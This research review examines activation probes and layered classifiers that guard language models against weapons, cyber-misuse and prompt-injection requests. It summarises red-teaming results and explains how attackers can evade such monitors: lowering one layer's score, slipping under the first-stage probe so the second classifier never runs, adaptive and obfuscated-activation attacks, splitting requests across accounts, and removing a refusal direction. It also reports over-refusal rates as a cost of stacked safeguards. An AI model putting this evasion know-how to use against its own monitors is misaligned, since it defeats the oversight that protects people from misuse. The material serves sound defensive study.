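*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Earlier versions relied entirely on separate language models that read the conversation and classified it as harmful or harmless. Anthropic trains these classifiers on artificial conversations based on a written set of rules, the "constitution" of the title. Running a second model on every conversation takes a lot of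 compute. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), found that linear probes could match a classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model with almost no extra compute.

### One weighted sum over every layer

At each token $t$, the new probe takes the activations from all $L$ layers, joins them into one long vector and computes

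$$z_t = \mathbf{w}^\top[\mathbf{h}_{1,t};\ \dots;\ \mathbf{h}_{L,t}] + b = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbf{w}_\ell^\top \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t} + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}$ has one weight for every coordinate of every layer, and $\mathbf{w}_\ell$ is the part for layer $\ell$. Training sets these weights and the constant $b$. The raw score $z_t$ can be any number, and the second formula turns it into a probability of harm. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 3 gives 0.95.

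For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 coordinates each, the sum takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, so in training the probe averages them over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

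Cunningham and colleagues got the best results by averaging scores over about 16 tokens ($M \approx 16$). If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3 and the passage counts as harmless, whereas 16 tokens that each score 2 average 2, which points to harm. In use, the probe keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training data have only one label for each exchange, meaning a prompt and its answer. A harmful exchange can begin with several harmless sentences, and the probe shouldn't learn to distrust those. Training therefore gives the error at each token a weight of

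$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

If an exchange had only two tokens, with averaged scores of 3 and −1, their weights would be 0.98 and 0.02, so a harmless opening hardly counts. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight goes to the tokens that came closest to causing a false alarm. Probes trained with neither the averaging nor the weighting missed the most attacks.

### 1.4% with all layers, on recorded attacks

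Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on different numbers of layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, and more succeeded against every probe that read fewer layers.

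The probe was tested on attacks from red-teamers who had contributed no exchanges to its training data. These attacks were recorded, though, so the red-teamers couldn't adapt them in response to the probe. The result is good evidence that different layers hold different information about harm, but it isn't evidence that a probe on more layers is harder to evade on purpose.

The probe adds up the contributions from all the layers, so an attacker only has to lower the total. Suppose three layers contribute 2, 1 and 1, and $b$ is −3, giving a score of 1. If the attacker reduces the first contribution to 0, the score falls to −1 and the probe passes the text, even though the other two layers still indicate harm. Unlike Representation Trajectory Verification, the probe doesn't check whether the layers fit together in the usual way.

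Other multi-layer detectors give mixed evidence on how much this matters. HiddenDetect also reduced several layers to a single score, and attackers who knew its design usually got past it. Sentinel's small classifier was clearly harder to evade when it read several layers instead of one, so the extra layers may help Anthropic's probe as well. A white-box attack on probes that read different numbers of layers would show whether they do, but Cunningham and colleagues did not run one.

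### The probe decides what a larger classifier reads

The finished system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange. This classifier is a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

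The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. It can flag this much because a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal.

Suppose, with invented thresholds, that the probe calls in the classifier when its own score is above −1, and that the system blocks an exchange when the final score is above 0:

| Probe's score | Classifier's score | Final score | Outcome |
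|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.625 | Blocked, though the probe alone would have passed it |
| 1 | −2 | −0.35 | Passed, though the probe alone would have blocked it |
| −1.5 | Not computed | Not computed | Passed without a second look |

The first two rows show that each part can correct the other. The last row shows the weak point. If an attacker gets the probe's score low enough, the text never reaches the second classifier, even if it is obviously harmful.

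Combining the scores works well because the two parts tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the recorded attacks by each classifier's score and compared the rankings. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. This is likely because the text classifiers use only the words, while the probe reads how the guarded model processes them.

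On the recorded attacks, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did much better than either. Adding a smaller text classifier to Haiku helped only a little. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used for testing, which slightly inflates the combined results, but the probe and Haiku did nearly as well with equal weights. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so the second stage is necessary to limit over-refusal.

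### 1,736 hours of red-teaming

Cunningham and colleagues tested complete systems by offering rewards of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks. Participants had only black-box access. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many questions, and their targets were eight questions about weapons. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an answer from an unguarded model. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

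| System | Red-team requests | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, even at half the detail. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to develop. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with 0.38% for Anthropic's original system, but their rebuilt version of that design refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused slightly fewer requests than the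 final one.

The probe's clearest contribution is saving compute. In the two-stage system without a probe, the first classifier used 77% of the compute and sent about 10% of traffic to the second. The probe replaces the first classifier, uses almost no compute, and sends on only 5.5% of traffic. The second classifier, which used the other 23%, therefore handles about 0.55 times as much traffic as before. This brings the total to 0.23 × 0.55, or about an eighth, of the earlier compute, which matches the table.

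It is much less certain whether the probe also made the system more secure. If the final system had been exactly as vulnerable as the one without a probe, red-teamers would have found an average of 1.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 requests, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. The two systems also guarded different Claude models. The recorded attacks are better evidence of a security benefit, because the probe and Haiku together did better on them than Haiku alone.

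The red-teaming was adaptive in that participants could see what the system refused and try again. It was also much larger than most tests of this kind, though a bounty may not attract the strongest attackers. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that had no probe, but experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert result for the final system.

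Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks similar to those that had beaten the oldest system lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic has since automated much of the search. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison between an automated red-teaming system and the bounties the company ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The system found more severe jailbreaks than the human participants in 23 of 24 test pairings and tied in the other, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. In one bounty, 430 hours of human work produced a severe jailbreak for only one of eight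 questions. These bounties took place months after the January paper, so they don't measure the system described there, but they suggest that the hours people spend without success are a poor guide to what a capable automated attacker could find.

### Two probes that read a single layer

Google also uses probes in Gemini, its main family of language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which dealt with requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's probes read one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and process only the prompt.

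They found that a linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of harmful requests in very long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. The probe they selected for further tests averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, and it missed only 3%. Anthropic's running average avoids this problem by giving most weight to recent tokens.

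Short windows, however, can cause false alarms. Kramár and colleagues tried a linear probe with a running average, similar to Anthropic's but on one layer and without the special training weights. It missed few long attacks, but it flagged 14% of very long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. They had tuned their training for larger probes, so these results may understate what a linear probe can do.

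The selected probe missed 2.4% of harmful requests disguised with publicly known jailbreaks. But when another Gemini model reworded requests to hide their purpose, the probe missed 183 of 431, or 42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier on the same prompts, missed 21%. The rewording model had one attempt at each request and got no feedback. An earlier version that did get feedback was not significantly better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation.

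In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI published *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, which describes a probe for cyber misuse that also reads one layer. They built it for Beam, a 501-billion-weight model that carries out long tasks with software tools. They tried three layers and chose the input to layer 26. The probe compresses the activation from 5,120 coordinates to 64, then passes it to a small network that carries a memory from token to token, so each score can reflect all earlier tokens.

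The probe was trained with a separate label for each request, action and explanation, whereas Anthropic used one label per exchange. This taught the probe to recognise where in a conversation the harm occurs. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations when its threshold was set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the same passages as text, detected 72.7%. The probe flagged 0.56% of a set of ordinary coding sessions.

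An automated red-teaming agent had made 15,507 attacks on Beam, of which 1,282 succeeded. To test the probe against jailbreaks, Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, and the probe missed 87 of them. The share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged therefore fell from 8.27% to 0.56%.

The result looks worse when counted by type of harmful behaviour. The agent tried 88 types and succeeded at least once on 77. The probe missed at least one success on 16 of those 77, and a real attacker needs only one. The agent also received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker with that feedback might do better.

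| Probe | Layers read | What it reads | Attacks used to test the probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | Prompts and answers | Recorded human attacks | 1.4% succeeded |
| Google | One, halfway through | Prompts | Requests reworded by a model without feedback | 42% missed |
| Reflection AI | One, the input to layer 26 | Prompts, answers and use of tools | Recorded automated attacks | 16 of 88 goals still reached |

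The figures don't show that reading all layers is better than reading one. The three groups used different attacks, thresholds and measures of success. The two single-layer probes also had a harder task, because requests to attack a computer system often resemble ordinary security work. None of the three tests in the table let an attacker adapt to the probe. Only Anthropic's red-teaming let attackers adapt, and it tested the complete system, of which the probe was one part.

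### What a hosted model hides from the attacker

The attacks on JBShield and Sentinel used the model's gradients and the detector's scores to improve a prompt step by step. Users of a hosted model don't have access to either. They can see whether the system blocked an exchange, but not how close it came to passing or which part of the system flagged it.

Keeping a probe's details secret helps, but not enough to rely on. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search usually beat one defence even without information about how it worked. An attacker could also develop prompts on an open-weight model with a home-made probe and hope they work on the deployed system. Many might not, because Chang and colleagues found that the most effective jailbreak often differed even between models trained on the same data, though their models were small. If a company hosts an open-weight model, attackers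 can compute the activations on their own machines, so only the probe's weights remain secret.

A host can also watch accounts over time. To measure their bounty programme this way, Cunningham and colleagues counted requests only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, a hundred times the rate for ordinary traffic. This excluded people who had joined for other reasons. A host could suspend accounts with such high refusal rates, whereas the bounty programme invited people to keep trying. An attacker who lost access after a few dozen refusals would struggle to make anything close to 198,000 attempts.

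Attackers can respond by opening more accounts or by dividing a harmful project into requests that look innocent one at a time. Some business customers also don't allow Anthropic to keep their conversations, which makes such patterns harder to detect. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for these customers that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stay in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic began testing it publicly in November 2026. On its *Security* page, Anthropic also announces a September 2026 report on malicious operations it detected and disrupted over eight months. Such reports are evidence that hosts act on the misuse they detect, but they can't measure how much goes undetected.

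Better automated attackers would weaken account monitoring, because they need fewer attempts. 智东西 reported that in a test for leaks of a model's private reasoning, Anthropic's red-teaming system found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200. An attacker can spread a few hundred requests over several accounts much more easily than a hundred thousand.

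These protections no longer apply when someone runs the model on their own computers. Alfano and colleagues explain how to add their probe to two widely used programs for running language models, but anyone can leave the probe out, whether it reads one layer or all of them.

A host can also retrain its probes after someone finds a jailbreak, or hold back a model until its safeguards are better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. A developer who has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded or add new safeguards to them.

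## When checking more layers makes an attack harder

The usual argument for several safeguards is that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all miss exactly the same attacks, 10% still get through.

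Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same comparison for ten ways of making AI systems safe, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. They conclude that it is often better to work on a less reliable method if it fails under different conditions from the others.

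### How much real checks overlap

Most pairs of checks lie somewhere between these extremes. For two checks that read the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that both miss an attack as

$$P_{\text{both}} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates, $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations (0.3 for a miss rate of 10%). If both miss rates are 10%, the joint rate is 1% at $\rho = 0$, 5.5% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 10% at $\rho = 1$.

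*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed 5.2%, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A list of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but the rules and one judge both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independence. Checks that work in different ways therefore overlapped much less than two of the same kind. Adding rules to the list cut its own miss rate by a fifth but caught none of the actions that three judges had all missed, so a check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds.

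Probes on two layers of one model are probably more like the two judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes on different models. Their errors were positively correlated in all 498 combinations of data set and model pair for one kind of probe, and in 89% for another. Two layers of the same model have more in common than two models do, because the later layer receives most of the earlier one's output.

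### Attackers who search for the overlap

These joint miss rates are averages over a fixed set of cases, but an adaptive attacker can keep searching for inputs that every check misses. Even an attacker who guesses blindly, with a 0.1% chance of success each time, has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. An attacker who can tell which guesses come close needs far fewer attempts.

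Alotaibi and Ahmed ran such an attack on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, including probes at an early and a middle layer. The attacker knew each safeguard and searched for fluent prompts that would get past it. The middle-layer probe caught 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the 100 prompts from this search. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard, 73% against the middle-layer probe and 75% against both probes together. The early-layer probe caught only 21% of the plain requests, so this result is weak evidence about how well two good probes would work together. The middle-layer probe did better on Llama-2-7B, where it blocked 49% of the prompts from the search.

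A larger combination did help, though less than the separate tests suggested. It left out the strongest safeguard, a separate guard model that classifies prompts and answers. The best of the other six let 65% of attacks through on its own. Since 47% of requests beat all six in separate tests, the combination was predicted to let 47% through, but an attacker who targeted the whole combination succeeded 57% of the time.

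Some of the overlap arose because certain harmful requests are easier to get answered, regardless of the safeguard. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards other than the guard model. Results from two runs of the same attack with no safeguard correlated at 0.62, about as highly as those for the most similar pairs of safeguards.

Researchers on image classifiers had already learned to test combined defences as a whole. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke three such combinations with adaptive attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, noticed that when an altered picture made a classifier mistake a dog for a car, its intermediate layers still mostly recognised a dog, so they combined the predictions of several layers. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness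 of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked the combination directly, and its accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on one standard set of pictures and from 48% to 14% on another. The intermediate layers had withstood an attack aimed at the final output, but this did not show that they would withstand one aimed at all of them.

According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), training defences towards similar goals can also give them similar weaknesses, so that an attack developed against one works on others.

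### The smallest change that passes two checks

A simple geometric model shows when two checks are harder to pass than one. Suppose each check flags an activation if its component along some direction is above a threshold. The two directions, $\mathbf{n}_1$ and $\mathbf{n}_2$, have length one, and $c$ is the cosine between them. A harmful prompt exceeds both thresholds by the same margin $m$. The attacker adds a change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the activation, which must lower both components by at least $m$:

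$$\mathbf{n}_1 \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta} \le -m, \qquad \mathbf{n}_2 \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta} \le -m$$

Adding the two conditions gives $(\mathbf{n}_1 + \mathbf{n}_2) \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta} \le -2m$. The size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ must be at least $2m$ divided by the length of $\mathbf{n}_1 + \mathbf{n}_2$. The square of that length is $1 + 1 + 2c$, and therefore

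$$\lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert \ \ge\ \frac{2m}{\sqrt{2 + 2c}} = m\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}$$

A change of this length in the direction opposite to $\mathbf{n}_1 + \mathbf{n}_2$ lowers both components by $m$, so it is the smallest change that works.

| Cosine between the checks | Smallest change that passes both |
|---|---|
| 1 (the same direction) | $m$ |
| 0 (perpendicular) | $1.41m$ |
| −0.9 (nearly opposite) | $4.47m$ |

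When the cosine is 1, any change that passes the first check also passes the second. When it is −0.9, lowering the first component by $m$ with the smallest possible change raises the second by $0.9m$, so the attacker loses on the second check most of what they gain on the first.

With $k$ mutually perpendicular checks, the attacker has to lower $k$ components by $m$ each, so by Pythagoras's theorem the smallest change that works has length $m\sqrt{k}$. Two checks with a cosine of −0.9 between them require as large a change as 20 perpendicular checks.

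If the checks partly agree, adding more of them helps even less. For $k$ checks with the same cosine $c$ between every pair, the derivation above gives

$$m\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports an average cosine of 0.25 between ten probes trained on different samples of the same data. If every pair had that cosine, an attacker would need a change of $1.75m$ to get past ten checks, and never more than $2m$ however many were added. At a cosine of 1, extra checks don't increase the required change. This may also be why Qwen2.5-7B with refusal spread over many neurons still gave harmful answers to 289 of 313 requests once an attacker removed a single direction. In this geometric model, the required change depends more on how much the checks conflict than on how many there are.

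Research on image models that perform several tasks at once partly supports this. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) derived a formula for how vulnerable such a model is when an attacker targets all its tasks together, and it is the inverse of the last formula. In their experiments, training on more tasks generally made models harder to attack. But in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) trained 935 models and found that extra tasks did not reliably help. The choice of tasks mattered more than their number, and adding an easily attacked task could make a model more vulnerable.

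### Where the geometry is too simple

The defender can make the checks conflict only up to a point, because harmless prompts have to pass them too. The attacker never has to move an activation farther than the activation of the nearest harmless prompt that passes, because checks that required a larger change would block that prompt as well.

An activation that looks completely harmless may no longer produce a harmful answer. Checks therefore help most when passing them makes the harmful answer harder to get. Derya and Sunar attributed the 7% success rate of their adaptive attack to a conflict of this kind, although their explanation is doubtful. *HARC* (2026) tries to build such a conflict into the model. It found that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions for harmfulness and refusal are most similar around layer 12 and drift apart in late layers. Its hypothesis is that some jailbreaks use this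 gap to suppress refusal whether or not the model recognises the harm. Coupling the two directions should make it harder to suppress one without the other, and it needs no additional checks.

The formula also assumes that both checks read one activation, which the attacker can change freely. Checks at two layers read two activations, and the model computes the later one from the earlier one. The relevant cosine is between the gradients of the two scores with respect to whatever the attacker controls. The residual stream carries a change forward from layer to layer, so the gradients for neighbouring layers probably align more often than they conflict. However, Liu and colleagues saw some conflict between early and later layers in their detector, Sentinel.

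Attackers who can only write prompts have even fewer options. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved under fairly general assumptions that, with probability one, no prompt exactly reproduces the activations that steering creates. The possible prompts are countable, while activations fill a continuous space, so almost no point in that space corresponds to a prompt. An attacker limited to prompts may therefore be unable to make the smallest change in the formula.

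This protects the model less than it seems to, because an attacker rarely needs an exact match. A linear check passes everything on one side of its threshold, so the prompt only has to land on that side. A jailbreaker can also rewrite the whole prompt, whereas someone attacking an image classifier has to keep the changes too small to see. Having to make a change 4.47 times as large therefore stops a jailbreaker only if the larger change takes longer to find or spoils the answer. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) evaded detectors that read thousands of activation dimensions, so reading many dimensions does not by itself protect a detector.

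### The robustness radius of AEGIS

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) presents a formal result about AEGIS, a detector that combines several layers. AEGIS looks for prompt injections in material that a model retrieves, such as web pages and emails. At each of three or seven layers, starting halfway through the model, it scores the text along a direction that separates instructions from ordinary information. One version flags the text if at least $\Gamma$ layers vote to flag it.

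The result concerns an attacker who directly changes the activations. Let $R_\ell$ be the smallest change that would make layer $\ell$ flag a harmless text. Chen and colleagues state that the smallest change that would make the whole detector flag it, which they call the robustness radius, is exactly $R_{(\Gamma)}$, the $\Gamma$-th smallest of these values.

The two-check formula shows that "exactly" is wrong. Suppose two layers have equal margins $m$ and both must vote to flag the text. The claimed radius is $m$, but the attacker has to satisfy both layers with one change, which requires a length of $m\sqrt{2/(1+c)}$. This length equals $m$ only when the cosine $c$ is 1. The published proof shows that no change shorter than $R_{(\Gamma)}$ can succeed, but not that a change of that length can. The true radius is never smaller than the claimed one, so the error can only make AEGIS look weaker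 than it is.

More importantly, the radius describes false alarms, so the result gives no protection against someone who plants a prompt injection and wants AEGIS to pass a harmful text. Requiring more votes even makes this attack easier. If all seven layers would flag an injection, the attacker has to stop four of them from flagging it when AEGIS requires four votes, but only two when it requires six. The result also covers only the voting version, while AEGIS by default adds up the layers' standardised scores.

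Chen and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the false alarm rate of a vote among $L$ layers, each with a false alarm rate of at most $\beta$:

$$Q \le \exp\!\left(-2L\left(\frac{\Gamma}{L}-\beta\right)^2\right)$$

If $\beta$ is 10%, the bound is 15% for two votes out of three, which is worse than using one layer, and 4.5% for four votes out of seven. The bound assumes that the layers' errors are independent, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be.

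In experiments on Qwen3-4B, AEGIS missed at most 0.2% of injections from eight attack methods, but none of the attacks targeted AEGIS. The paper's text gives a false alarm rate of 0.29%, while its table gives 0.029, or 2.9%, which fits the accuracy figures. Checking more layers did not always help. On Llama-3.1-8B, AEGIS missed 22.3% of one kind of injection with three layers from the middle of the model and 3.9% with seven. When the layers started slightly later, it missed 3.1% with three and 5.0% with seven.

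### The costs of spreading safety

Over-refusal is the best-measured drawback. If any one of three checks can block a request, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they block about 3% if their errors are independent and 1% if they all wrongly block the same requests. Checks with independent errors therefore catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured both effects on Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones:

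| Safeguards | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection, and the difference between 3% and 2% could easily be chance. The other six safeguards mainly added refusals. The full system also refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these refusals to two safeguards that change how the model writes its answer.

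Spreading safety within a model has reduced compliance with harmless prompts by less than this. Fail-closed alignment, for example, lowered average compliance with harmless prompts that sound alarming from 92.4% to 79.6%. A defender can also run a second check before refusing, as Anthropic does by having another classifier read the exchanges that its probe flags. Requiring several checks to agree also reduces false alarms, but it makes evasion easier, as it does with AEGIS.

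Researchers have only partly measured how much compute retraining takes. Fail-closed alignment takes ten rounds of training, and a developer would probably have to repeat them for each new model, since Chang and colleagues found that refusal directions differ even between models trained on the same data. But each weight update takes much less compute than in adversarial training, and the finished model needs no extra computation when it answers. Coalson and Hong's largest model had 14 billion weights, so the compute needed to retrain much larger models has to be extrapolated. Detectors avoid most of this compute because the defender trains only the detector.

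The claim that spread-out safety is harder to locate, audit and update so far rests mostly on argument. A developer who knows that refusal depends heavily on one direction can measure it, remove it to see what changes, or weaken it if the model is overcautious. This is harder when ten directions or thousands of neurons contribute. The closest thing to evidence is that the usual searches found no direction that controlled refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, but that doesn't show how much harder the model is to correct.

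One reply is that developers can audit what a model does without knowing where its refusals come from, though such tests can miss rare failures. A single direction may also give developers false confidence, because it may not be the only way the model represents refusal. The objection is weaker for detectors, because a developer can retrain or replace a probe without changing the model, even if the probe reads every layer. To measure the added difficulty for trained defences, researchers could introduce the same fault into a model with concentrated refusal and one with spread-out refusal, then compare how long developers take to correct it and what else they break.
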